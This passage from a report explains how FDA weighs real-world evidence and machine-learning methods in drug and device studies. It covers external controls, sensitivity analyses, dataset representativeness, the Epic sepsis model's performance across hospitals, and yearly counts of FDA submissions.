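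The draft therefore asks sponsors to describe every data source they examined, explain why they chose or rejected each one, and keep a record of who accessed the data and what they analyzed. Sponsors should submit the statistical analysis plan before the first participant enrolls. As in the device guidance, the people who write the plan shouldn't see the controls' outcomes.

The sponsor should also decide in advance how similar the groups must be after adjustment. One measure is the standardized mean difference, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers often accept a value below 0.1, though FDA doesn't endorse any single threshold.

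In the running example, the sponsor could ask the hospitals for the past patients' original scans. The same radiologists could then measure tumors in both groups without knowing who received which treatment, as FDA recommends where possible. This would be better than comparing a radiologist's measurements with a language model's reading of notes, though it wouldn't help where no scan was taken.

### When FDA finds an external control convincing

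In its June 2026 draft on substantial evidence, FDA describes six conditions under which externally controlled trials can support a drug's effectiveness:

- Doctors understand well how the disease develops without the drug.
- The external group is very similar to the treated group.
- Other treatments that affect the outcome are also very similar.
- The outcome is objective and meaningful, and researchers define and determine it in comparable ways.
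- Follow-up starts at a comparable point.
- The estimated effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

The last condition can make up for some weakness in the others. If 60% of past patients had progression and 50% of the trial's participants did, missing scans alone could explain the difference, as the earlier example with 80 undocumented patients showed. They could not explain a difference between 60% and 10%.

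FDA says in its 2023 draft that in many situations this design is unlikely to credibly show that a drug is effective, and that it may be inappropriate when the sponsor expects a modest effect. FDA also advises against using it to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, since bias could easily hide a real difference.

The two drafts on study design still appear not to be final. FDA's 2026 list of *newly added guidance documents*, which runs to 20 October, does not include either as final, and the June draft on substantial evidence cites both as drafts.

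| FDA guidance | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Externally controlled trials (February 2023) | Trial participants compared with people outside the trial | Draft |
| Non-interventional studies (March 2024) | Marketed drugs in ordinary care | Draft |
| M14 (March 2026) | Safety studies of marketed medicines using real-world data | Final |

M14 comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug industry groups write common guidelines. In its notice *M14 General Principles on Planning, Designing, Analyzing, and Reporting of Non-Interventional Studies* (2026), FDA says the recommendations also apply to non-interventional studies of effectiveness. But the guideline excludes trials with external comparators, such as the one in the running example, and doesn't address AI.

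### What machine learning adds to the comparison

The FDA doesn't recommend a particular method for analyzing these trials. Most methods adjust for recorded differences in one of two ways, and machine learning can help with both.

Some analysts weight past patients using a propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics is in the treated group, which here is the trial. Others use an outcome model, which predicts from the same characteristics what would have happened to each participant on the older treatments. In older versions of both models, an analyst must specify how the characteristics combine. Machine learning can find more complicated patterns among hundreds of variables, such as an age effect that differs by tumor type.

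Doubly robust estimation combines the two. It starts with the outcome model's average prediction for the trial's participants, then corrects that average using the model's errors on past patients, with more weight on those who resemble the participants:

estimated rate = average of m(X) over participants + (1/n) × sum over past patients of w(X) × [Y − m(X)]

X is a person's recorded characteristics, and m(X) is the predicted chance of progression on the older treatments. Y is 1 if a past patient had progression and 0 otherwise. The number of participants is n. The weight w(X) is the propensity score divided by one minus the propensity score.

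Suppose the trial has 100 participants, of whom 80 have limited disease and 20 have widespread disease. The 400 past patients are split evenly between the two groups. The disease progressed in 80 of the 200 with limited disease and 160 of the 200 with widespread disease, which is 60% of all past patients. In the trial, it progressed in 48 of the 100 participants, so the drug looks 12 percentage points better than the older treatments.

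Each past patient with limited disease gets a weight of 0.4 (80 trial participants divided by 200 past patients), and each with widespread disease gets a weight of 0.1 (20 divided by 200). With these weights, the past patients match the trial's mix of 80 people with limited disease and 20 with widespread disease. Their progression rate is then 48%, which shows that the drug's apparent advantage came entirely from the difference in patient mix.

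The combined formula gives the right answer even if one of its models is wrong:

| Outcome model | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct (40% and 80%) | Correct | 48% | 0 | 48% |
| Wrong (60% for everyone) | Correct | 60% | −12 points | 48% |
| Correct | Wrong (0.25 for everyone) | 48% | 0 | 48% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60% | 0 | 60% |

A flexible model can undermine the correction by memorizing its training data. If it reproduces the past patients' outcomes perfectly, its errors on them are zero, so the formula makes no correction even if the model predicts badly for everyone else. Analysts therefore split the sample, for example into five parts. They train the models on four parts and make predictions for the fifth, then rotate until every patient has a prediction from models that never saw that patient's data. Yang and colleagues note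 that this approach, known as double or debiased machine learning, supports valid confidence intervals when the usual assumptions hold.

### What machine learning cannot add

One of those assumptions is that the records contain every important characteristic that differs between the groups and affects the outcome. If frailty is missing from the records, both models in the formula are wrong for the same reason, and neither double robustness nor a more powerful algorithm can correct the error.

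The trial participants and past patients must also overlap in their characteristics. If the trial admits only people with a certain genetic marker and hospitals began testing for it last year, few past patients will be known to qualify. A model can still produce predictions for such people, but only by extrapolating from other patients. A propensity model that predicts trial membership almost perfectly is a bad sign, because it means hardly any past patients resemble the participants.

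Giving a model every available variable can also bias the estimated treatment effect. If a drug works by shrinking tumors, adjusting for post-treatment tumor size removes part of the drug's benefit from the estimate. An algorithm that selects variables only for predictive accuracy would probably make this error, and FDA asks sponsors of non-interventional studies to check for it.

FDA also cautions that more complex analyses usually need more assumptions, which sponsors often can't justify.

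Some researchers have used generative AI to create a control group. In a 2026 study described by Yang and colleagues, Kakularam and colleagues trained a model on data from 1,377 patients in earlier trials and a registry. They then replaced the placebo group of SORAML, a randomized trial of sorafenib in acute myeloid leukemia, with artificial patients and compared these with 134 sorafenib patients. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, was 0.66 with the artificial controls and 0.64 with the real placebo group.

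The agreement is impressive, but the researchers could check it only because they had a placebo group, which a sponsor that needed artificial controls wouldn't have. The artificial patients also reproduce any confounding in the training data, and the study's confidence interval leaves out the generative model's uncertainty. Yang and colleagues classify the result as exploratory. That seems right, since a generated control group adds no information about the older treatments beyond what was in the original records, and reviewers can at least inspect those.

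### Measuring frailty from notes

Machine learning can help more directly by finding the missing characteristic. The European Medicines Agency's edition of M14, *ICH M14 Guideline on general principles on planning, designing, analysing, and reporting* (2025), includes frailty among the confounders that researchers commonly consider. Doctors may not code frailty, but their notes might say that a patient uses a walker or can't climb stairs.

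Suppose a language model finds 80% of the frail patients in the earlier example and labels no one else as frail. Among patients not labeled frail, 11% of the treated patients die and 13% of the controls die, because a larger share of the controls are frail patients the model missed. If the analyst weights the controls so that the same share is labeled frail as in the treated group, the risk ratio rises from 0.70 to about 0.88. That removes more than half of the false benefit, but the useless drug still seems to prevent about one death in eight.

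The trial in the running example would probably assess fitness at enrollment with a standard scale, but the past patients' fitness would come from notes. This difference in measurement could introduce a new bias, so the sponsor would have to validate the fitness variable as carefully as the outcome.

### How much hidden confounding would explain the result

The FDA wants sponsors to plan how they will assess confounders they can't measure. One check uses a negative control, an outcome the drug can't affect. If patients taking a cancer drug that doesn't affect bones have fewer broken hips than the comparison group, they were probably less frail to begin with.

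The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, puts a number on the problem. It is the smallest strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result, after adjustment for the measured ones. For a risk ratio (RR) below 1, the formula is:

E-value = 1/RR + √[1/RR × (1/RR − 1)]

For a ratio of 0.50, this is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To account for the whole ratio, a hidden factor that was 3.4 times as common among the controls would have to multiply the risk of death by at least 3.4. If one association is weaker, the other must be stronger. A factor that only triples the risk would have to be at least four times as common among the controls, and usually more. For example, frailty that tripled the risk would account for the ratio if it affected 10% of treated patients and 70% of controls.

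A high E-value doesn't show that no such factor exists. The useless drug's ratio of 0.70 has an E-value of 2.2, and frailty exceeded that on both measures, since it tripled the risk and was 2.5 times as common among the controls. Whether an E-value of 3.4 is high depends on the disease, and in advanced cancer a patient's general fitness can affect survival very strongly. Several weaker factors can also combine to have the same effect as one strong one.

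The E-value does not account for biases other than confounding. The ratio of 0.74 that came entirely from immortal time has an E-value of about 2.0, though no confounder was involved. The E-value also does not account for chance unless the sponsor calculates it for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. If the interval around 0.50 runs from 0.31 to 0.80, the E-value for 0.80 is only 1.8.

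A calculation with plausible numbers for a specific confounder is usually more informative. If a study found a ratio of 0.50 and frailty was distributed as in the first example, the corrected ratio would be 0.50 divided by 0.70, or 0.71, so the drug would still appear to work, but much less well. The sponsor can repeat this with other frailty rates and report which ones would eliminate the benefit. FDA recommends planning these analyses in advance, as well as others that vary the assumptions about missing data or the statistical model.

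### Prognostic scores in a randomized trial

Companies use the term "digital twin" both for artificial control patients and for a much safer method. In this method, researchers train a model on past patients, then use it to predict how each person in a new randomized trial would do without the new drug. The trial keeps its real control group, and researchers include the prediction, called a prognostic score, in the analysis only as one more baseline characteristic.

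In a simple version of that analysis, the adjusted effect is the difference between the groups' average outcomes, minus a multiple of the difference between their average scores. The researchers calculate the scores from information collected before treatment, so the drug can't affect them. Because assignment is random, the average scores differ only by chance, however wrong the model is. If the model overestimates everyone's decline by 10 points, the error is the same in both groups and cancels out. If its scores are unrelated to patients' outcomes, the analysis gives them almost no weight.

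A score that predicts the outcome well makes the estimated treatment effect more precise by accounting for variation in outcomes that was predictable before treatment. The variance of the estimate falls to roughly 1 − R² of its original value, where R is the correlation between score and outcome. For the same precision, a study therefore needs about 9% fewer participants if the correlation is 0.3, and 25% fewer if it is 0.5.

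Yang and colleagues report testing a model on data from AWARE, a completed trial with 453 participants who had early Alzheimer's disease. Researchers trained the model on data from 6,736 people in earlier trials and observational studies. Adjusting for the model's scores reduced the unexplained variation in outcomes by 9% to 15%, so a trial that needed 1,000 participants could have enrolled about 850 to 910 instead. This reduction is useful because Alzheimer's trials are slow and expensive, but the trial would still need a control group. Adjusting for a few ordinary baseline measurements may give part of the same gain, so a sponsor should check how much the model adds to them.

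Regulators are much more comfortable with this use. In 2022, EMA qualified one such procedure, PROCOVA, for mid-stage and late-stage trials whose outcome is a continuous measurement, such as a cognitive score. Sponsors must train the model on data from outside the trial and specify it before anyone learns who received which treatment. FDA's final guidance of May 2023 addresses the general method rather than a specific procedure, and supports adjusting for baseline characteristics that predict the outcome.

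### Adding past patients to a randomized control group

Hybrid designs add patients from outside the trial to a randomized control group. Comparing the outside patients with the randomized controls shows whether their outcomes differ, and a rule can reduce the outside patients' influence if they do. FDA's 2023 draft guidance doesn't discuss hybrid designs.

Yang and colleagues describe an analysis of DEVOTE, a trial comparing two insulins in 7,637 people with type 2 diabetes. When researchers simply pooled the trial data with insurance claims data from similar patients, the estimated effect at two years changed direction. A method that estimated and removed the bias in the claims data gave more sensible results. At 18 months, the difference in major heart problems was −0.65 percentage points (interval −1.29 to −0.001), compared with −0.70 (−1.89 to 0.48) in the trial alone.

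The researchers presented this as evidence that one insulin was better, but they chose the analysis after the trial. The interval barely excludes zero, and the two-year interval includes it. Yang and colleagues rate the finding as exploratory, although they think the same design could provide primary evidence if a sponsor specified it in advance with a rule that limits the bias.

### How often record-based studies match randomized trials

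RCT-DUPLICATE is the best-known attempt to test whether routine data can reproduce trial results. Its researchers imitated 32 randomized trials, 30 completed and 2 ongoing, in three US insurance claims databases. They registered every protocol before the analysis.

Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the claims-based and randomized results across the 32 pairs. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the claims data could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. A high correlation doesn't mean the results agree, because the correlation could be perfect even if every claims-based study made the drug look 20% better than the trial did.

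Broader reviews are less encouraging. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (2026) compared 106 pairs of emulations and trials and found moderate agreement, which improved when researchers matched the trial's baseline conditions and outcomes more closely or linked several data sources. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (2021) examined 29 earlier reviews and found a small median difference between observational and randomized results, with a ratio of 0.92. But 43.2% of the comparisons showed what the researchers considered an extreme difference, and in 17.6% the results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

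Supporters of real-world evidence emphasize the 0.93. They argue that most failures have causes a reviewer can check for beforehand, such as data that lack the trial's outcome, so FDA could identify which studies to trust. For example, insurance claims often don't show which drugs patients received in hospital, so a claims study that needs this information shouldn't go ahead.

Skeptics answer that the researchers sorted the trials into close and less close imitations in a post hoc analysis. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* also describes how they selected trials that looked feasible to imitate, so the overall figure may be better than a typical study would achieve. And when FDA has to decide about one drug and there is no trial to compare the study with, a good average doesn't show whether that study is among the failures.

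The numbers are consistent with both interpretations. The evidence supports using a well-designed study of records to add to trial findings, for example by covering a longer follow-up period. It gives much weaker support for relying on such a study alone, particularly when the effect is small. Yang and colleagues similarly treat these results as supporting evidence when there is also a trial and as hypotheses when there is not.

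These studies are also only indirect evidence about the running example. RCT-DUPLICATE took both treatment groups from the same claims databases. The sponsor would compare trial volunteers with past patients in ordinary care, which adds differences in scanning, supportive treatment and willingness to join a trial. Cancer treatments are also harder to compare because patients often receive several in succession. In *Trastuzumab in early curative breast cancer*, Voelskow, Garcia-Albeniz and colleagues (2025) compared Swedish records with two randomized trials and noted that few such comparisons existed in oncology. They singled out the difficulty of defining outcomes such as disease-free survival, which combines several kinds of event.

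If an earlier randomized trial in the same cancer gave its control group one of the older treatments, the sponsor could test its method by building an external control for that trial from the same hospitals' records, using the same language model and the same adjustment. It could then compare the external control's progression rate with that of the real control group. A difference of ten percentage points would be a good reason to run a randomized trial instead, though a match wouldn't prove that the method works for the new drug.

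## Whether the data and the test results represent the patients

Even a fair comparison between the new drug and older treatments may hold only for people like those in the data. The past patients in the sponsor's data may come from a few specialist hospitals, while doctors everywhere could prescribe the drug after approval. A sponsor has to check separately for three problems. The records may leave out some of the people who will use the product. The model may make more mistakes with one group of patients than with another. It may also work well at the hospitals where the sponsor tested it and badly at others.

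### Who appears in a database

Health databases are not random samples of patients. An insurer's claims cover only its own members, so a database of claims from employers' insurance plans leaves out uninsured people and loses people when they change jobs. A hospital's records cover only the people who reached it, and someone who can't afford a visit or lives three hours from an oncologist may be diagnosed late or never.

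The choice of hospital can matter just as much. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at four US health systems. Black patients made up 5% of hospital encounters at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), 15% at the University of Michigan, 43% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 66% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. OHSU's data included 53 sepsis cases among Black patients over 17 months, while Emory's included 1,074 over two months.

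If a model found 60% of those cases at each site, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 72% at OHSU and from 57% to 63% at Emory. A company that bought only OHSU's records would therefore know little about how well its model works for Black patients, even if it cleaned the data carefully.

### Reweighting to the people who will use the product

When a group is underrepresented in the database, an analyst can give each of its members more weight. The weight is the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the database.

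Suppose 20% of the people who would take the sponsor's drug live in rural areas, but only 5% of the past patients in the sponsor's database do (20 of 400). The disease progressed within six months in 70% of the rural patients and 50% of the others, so the overall rate in the database is 51%. Each rural patient gets a weight of 4 (20% divided by 5%), and each of the others gets a weight of 0.84 (80% divided by 95%). The weighted rate is 54%, which is correct for a population that is 20% rural.

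The correction makes the estimate less precise because the estimate then relies heavily on a few people. Analysts measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

| Rural patients among the 400 | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 1 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 271 |
| 4 | 20 | 86 |
| 0 | None possible | None |

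If the data include only four rural patients, a different outcome for one of them would move the overall rate by five percentage points. If the data include none, the analyst has no rural patients to weight and can only assume that they resemble the others.

Reweighting also assumes that the rural patients in the database resemble those outside it. Those who travel to a specialist hospital may be fitter or richer than their neighbors. If 80% of all rural patients had progression, the true overall rate would be 56%, but reweighting would still give 54%.

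The weighting in the previous section instead made past patients resemble the trial's participants, so its result applies to people like those participants. If the trial enrolled hardly any rural patients, weighting the past patients can't show how well the drug works for rural patients.

### How an overall figure can hide a gap

A model may work better for some patients than for others even when the records are representative. In the invented test below, the larger group of patients has 900 of the 1,000 true cases.

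| | True cases | Cases the model finds | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Larger group | 900 | 828 | 92% | 90% to 94% |
| Smaller group | 100 | 72 | 72% | 63% to 81% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

A sponsor that reported only the last row would show a sensitivity of 90% with a narrow interval, even though the model misses 28% of cases in the smaller group and 8% in the larger one.

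The gap could be much worse without changing the overall figure. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the lowest sensitivity a group could have:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of the cases

If a model's overall sensitivity is 90%, its sensitivity in a group with 10% of the cases could be zero, because it could find every case in the larger group and none in the smaller one. Even in a group with half the cases, sensitivity could be as low as 80%.

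The overall sensitivity also depends on the mix of patients. At a hospital where the smaller group had 30% of the cases, the same model would have an overall sensitivity of 86%. A sponsor that used 90% to correct that hospital's event rate would get the wrong rate, so it should apply each group's own error rates.

Subgroup results can also mislead if the reference standard is worse for one group. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) describes a widely used algorithm that used spending on a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was, and so underestimated illness in Black patients. A test that compared its predictions only with spending could have found them accurate for every group.

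### How many cases each group needs

The simplest formula for the 95% interval around a sensitivity p, measured on n true cases, is:

p ± 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

For the smaller group, with 100 cases, this gives an interval of 63% to 81%. If the test had included only 25 of the group's cases and the model had found 18 of them, sensitivity would again be 72%, but the interval would be 54% to 90%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 52% to 86%. With so few cases, the sponsor couldn't tell whether the model misses about one case in seven or nearly half of them.

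Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many cases. To estimate a sensitivity of 72% to within five percentage points, the sponsor needs about 310 true cases from the smaller group. If 10% of patients in each group have the outcome and the smaller group makes up 10% of all patients, a random sample would need about 31,000 patients. If the sponsor samples the groups separately, it needs only about 3,100 patients from the smaller group and 1,140 from the larger one, where sensitivity is higher and so takes fewer cases to estimate. It must weight the two samples when it calculates the overall figure.

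Published tests are often too small to compare results between groups of patients, such as the two sexes. Walston and colleagues calculated that a study of software for detecting tuberculosis would need 139 patients of each sex who had the disease to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. If 10% of patients had tuberculosis, the study would need about 2,800 patients, but one study with that prevalence had 1,232. The researchers judged that 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined might be too small to compare the sexes.

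A sponsor should choose the important subgroups before the test, based on who will use the product and where the model has a plausible reason to fail, and make sure each has enough cases. Testing every subgroup it can think of risks finding gaps that aren't real. If a model worked equally well for everyone and the sponsor compared 20 independent groups with the overall result at the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce at least one apparently significant gap about 64% of the time.

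### What FDA asks about representativeness

For drugs, FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI models sets out what the agency expects of the data. FDA asks for "sufficient numbers of representative participants" in the data used to build a model and expects the test data to meet the same standard. It warns that a model can learn features peculiar to some groups and may perform worse for groups that appear rarely in its training data. FDA also asks sponsors to explain how the test data apply to the model's intended role.

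The draft doesn't explicitly ask for results by subgroup, though a reviewer could reasonably request them as part of the sponsor's account of potential biases. The FDA would make its expectations clearer by adding subgroup results to its testing recommendations, at least for high-risk models.

Under the final device guidance on real-world evidence, generalizability is part of relevance. At the February 2026 town hall, FDA policy analyst Hajira Ahmad described generalizability as whether the study sample represents those patients in the data source who reflect the product's intended users. A sponsor therefore has to compare the sample with both the data source and the people who will use the device. A study could include every eligible patient in a registry and still fail this test if the registry covers only teaching hospitals. The guidance also covers whether data are consistent across sites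 and over time.

### Trial-diversity policy since January 2025

Who joins clinical trials also affects this evidence, because an external control matched to a trial has a similar mix of patients. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 required sponsors to submit diversity action plans with their trial protocols, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). FDA issued draft guidance on these plans in June 2024. Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website* explains that the Act gave the agency nine months after the comment period to finalize the guidance, which made the deadline 26 June 2025.

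In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion programs. FDA then took the draft off its website. AJMC's *FDA quietly removes draft guidance on diversity in clinical trials* reported that the agency made no formal announcement. FDA also removed the pages of Project Equity, its oncology center's program for underrepresented patients. OPB's *FDA initiative for diversity in cancer studies disappears* (2025) said the program had covered rural patients and people facing economic or language barriers, as well as racial and ethnic minorities.

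The FDA kept a final guidance from 2020 that recommends broader eligibility criteria and practical help, such as longer clinic hours for people who work. In *Status check*, DiAngelo (2025) suggested that the agency kept it because it doesn't focus on race or ethnicity.

A court soon ordered FDA to restore deleted pages. The draft on diversity action plans was back online on 12 February 2025, along with a draft on collecting race and ethnicity data, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA begins restoring some documents following court order*. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told senators at his confirmation hearing that he would finalize the draft on diversity action plans, but FDA appears not to have issued a final version. DiAngelo points out that FDA can't put the requirement into effect until it does.

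FDA has continued to ask about differences between the sexes. In January 2026, it reissued a draft guidance on enrolling women and estimating treatment effects in both sexes. The draft also covers non-interventional studies. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA revises guidance on studying sex differences, removing gender references* that the new version drops references to gender, diversity and intersex traits. FDA had made similar changes to a device guidance in March 2025.

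The scientific reasons for testing a model on the people who will use it still apply. The AI draft was written two weeks before the executive order and describes data management as a way of "promoting health equity". FDA may well delete that phrase from a final version, but it could keep the recommendation on representative data, which applies equally to age, disease stage and type of hospital.

### The Epic sepsis model at new hospitals

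Developers often set aside a random part of their data for testing. Those test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients, so the result can't show how well the model would work at other hospitals. A language model might learn that "PD" in one cancer center's notes means progressive disease, then misread notes from a hospital where it means Parkinson's disease. To check for such problems, developers can train a model on all their hospitals except one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each hospital.

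The best-known failure at new sites involved the first sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of health record systems. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

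Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model at three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and also lists a 2023 study in which AUROCs at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

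Patel and colleagues combined the results from 11 sites into an average of 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70 for that average. Five of the 11 sites fall outside the interval, and a rough calculation from the site results suggests that another hospital could expect a result between about 0.50 and 0.79. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs this wider range, which developers seldom report.

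The model's design was part of the problem. According to Wong and colleagues, it used antibiotic orders as a predictor, though doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. In 2022, Epic released a second version with a different algorithm and a clinical definition of sepsis. Epic also retrains this version on each hospital's past patients, whereas the first version's coefficients were fixed, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

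Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters and compared the sites at whatever score cutoff caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score cutoff for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but at least three-quarters of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. The cutoffs differed greatly between sites, even though Epic had tuned the model to each one. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

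These results also make the model look somewhat better than it is. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of evaluation and had no blood count yet, which excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases counted as missed, sensitivity there would be about 42% instead of 60%, though doctors may have recognized many of them without the model's help.

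By August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the second version, and more than 100 still used the first.

### What FDA's public summaries disclose

A hospital that wants to know whether a device was tested on patients similar to its own usually has to rely on the summary FDA publishes after authorization, but most summaries omit this information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices that FDA had authorized by July 2023. Only 4.5% of the summaries described the demographics of the patients in the device's study, and 8.7% gave performance for any subgroup. The number of test sites was given in 18.4% of summaries, and the median among those was four.

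Reporting has improved since then. Almarie and colleagues found that 43.5% of summaries for the 168 devices authorized in 2024 gave the patients' sex and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. An earlier review found that race or ethnicity was reported for only 3.6% of devices authorized from 1995 to 2023. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read the summaries of devices authorized up to July 2025. The share that mentioned tests at several sites rose from about 20% to more than half, while the share with prospective tests, which follow new patients, stayed near 10%. The model's count of sites matched human reviewers' counts 82% of the time, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

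The demographics of a test group are also much less useful than separate results for each demographic group. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that 505 of 903 devices had a reported clinical performance study. Of those, 28.7% had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups. Journal articles often lack subgroup results too. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 published tests of commercial radiology software, and only 77 gave both the number of patients and the results for any sex, age, or racial or ethnic group.

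A figure missing from a summary doesn't prove that the company skipped the test or that FDA never saw the result. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, acknowledge that gaps in public evidence don't necessarily mean poor oversight. But they found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices, and just three of those trials reported on race or ethnicity, so the trials fill few of the gaps. FDA could fix much of this with little effort by requiring every summary to include a short table with the number of sites, plus the number of cases and the sensitivity for each main group.

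### One general model or local validation

Supporters of a single general model can argue that it is easier to test on small groups of patients. Few hospitals see enough patients with a rare cancer, or from a small ethnic group, to measure a model's errors in them, but a hundred hospitals together might. A single fixed model also gives FDA one product to review. If every hospital retrains its own version, a good result at one doesn't establish that the others work, and each version can learn local patterns, such as which patients doctors choose to scan.

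Many hospitals also have too few cases to test a model locally. Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 sepsis cases. In the MetroHealth analysis, 1.8% of encounters involved sepsis, so finding that many cases would take about 20,500 encounters. MetroHealth would reach this number in under three months. A hospital with the same sepsis rate and 5,000 encounters a year would need about four years, and might have replaced the model by then.

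Those who favor local validation respond that a model can perform well on average and still fail at a particular hospital. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals test Epic's models on their own patients before relying on them, as do Wong and colleagues. The first version's AUROCs ranged from barely better than chance to 0.72 across the nine hospitals, which supports that advice. The different cutoffs for the second version also support it.

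Epic's second version doesn't show whether local training is better, because Epic changed the algorithm, the definition of sepsis and the training data at the same time. But a hospital can test a general model locally without retraining it, by measuring its errors and setting its own cutoff. This approach seems best for most devices, with small hospitals pooling their results with those of similar hospitals.

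Unlike a device maker, the sponsor in the running example knows exactly which hospitals its 400 past patients came from. Testing the language model at an unrelated hospital network shows how accurately it reads unfamiliar notes, but the comparison with the trial depends on the model's errors at the hospitals that supplied the external control. If there were six such hospitals, the sponsor could have oncologists read 50 charts from each. If the charts from one hospital included 30 true cases of progression and the model found 27, its sensitivity there would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%. A sample that small couldn't reveal a shortfall of a few percentage points, but the sponsor could spot a hospital where the model found only half the cases and have oncologists read all of that hospital's charts instead of using the model.

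## What FDA has decided on submissions with real-world evidence

The public record of FDA's decisions on real-world evidence for drugs and biological products consists mainly of yearly counts, a catalogue of examples and documents from individual reviews. Sponsors can use it to check whether FDA has accepted evidence similar to their own.

FDA publishes the counts under an agreement tied to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), under which companies pay for reviews and the agency commits to certain goals. FDA counts a study only if real-world data supply its main outcome, an external control, or safety data needed for an approval or a post-approval study. It would leave out a trial that used records only to find participants.

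### How many submissions FDA has received

The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from FDA's *Real-World Evidence Submissions to the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research* and *Real-World Evidence Submissions to the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research*. The 2025 figures come from Walker's *FDA releases latest figures on real-world evidence use in regulatory submissions*. Fiscal 2025 ran from October 2024 through September 2025.

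| Submissions with real-world evidence | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug center: study protocols | 10 | 11 | 31 |
| Drug center: applications FDA acted on | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Drug center: final reports of post-approval studies | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Biologics center: study protocols | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Biologics center: applications FDA acted on | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Biologics center: final reports of post-approval studies | 0 | 5 | 1 |

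In 2023 and 2024, 18 of the drug center's 21 protocols were mainly about safety, and all 21 were for observational studies. In 2025, 15 of its 31 protocols were about effectiveness, five were for externally controlled trials and one was for a randomized trial. But 24 of the 31 were for studies that companies had to do, or had agreed to do, after approval. Only four were for products FDA had not yet approved, like the drug in the running example.

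Three of the drug center's protocols used health records as a data source in 2023, four did in 2024 and 11 did in 2025. In 2025, 12 protocols used registries, seven used insurance claims and ten used other sources, with some using more than one. The biologics center's 27 protocols over the three years were all for observational studies. None of its 2023 protocols used health records, but eight of its 15 protocols in 2024 did.

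Of the ten drug applications in 2025, FDA approved five, and the real-world evidence contributed to four of those approvals. Another four received complete responses, letters refusing approval of an application in its present form. FDA refused to file the tenth, meaning it declined to begin a full review.

These results don't show how often FDA accepts the evidence itself. FDA counts an application whether or not the evidence affected the outcome, and it can refuse a drug for unrelated reasons, such as problems at a factory. The agency names the drugs it approved but not the ones it refused, so outsiders usually can't tell why it refused a drug.

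The counts may also be incomplete. FDA's *CBER Biological Product Approvals that Used Real-World Evidence*, part of its catalogue of examples, lists two approvals from fiscal 2025, one in November 2024 and one in September 2025, but the biologics center reported no applications for that year. Vonvendi may have missed the criteria because its real-world evidence was only supportive. That reason doesn't apply to the other product, the gene therapy Kebilidi, because its external control was part of the main evidence of effectiveness.

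### Comparison groups that FDA accepted

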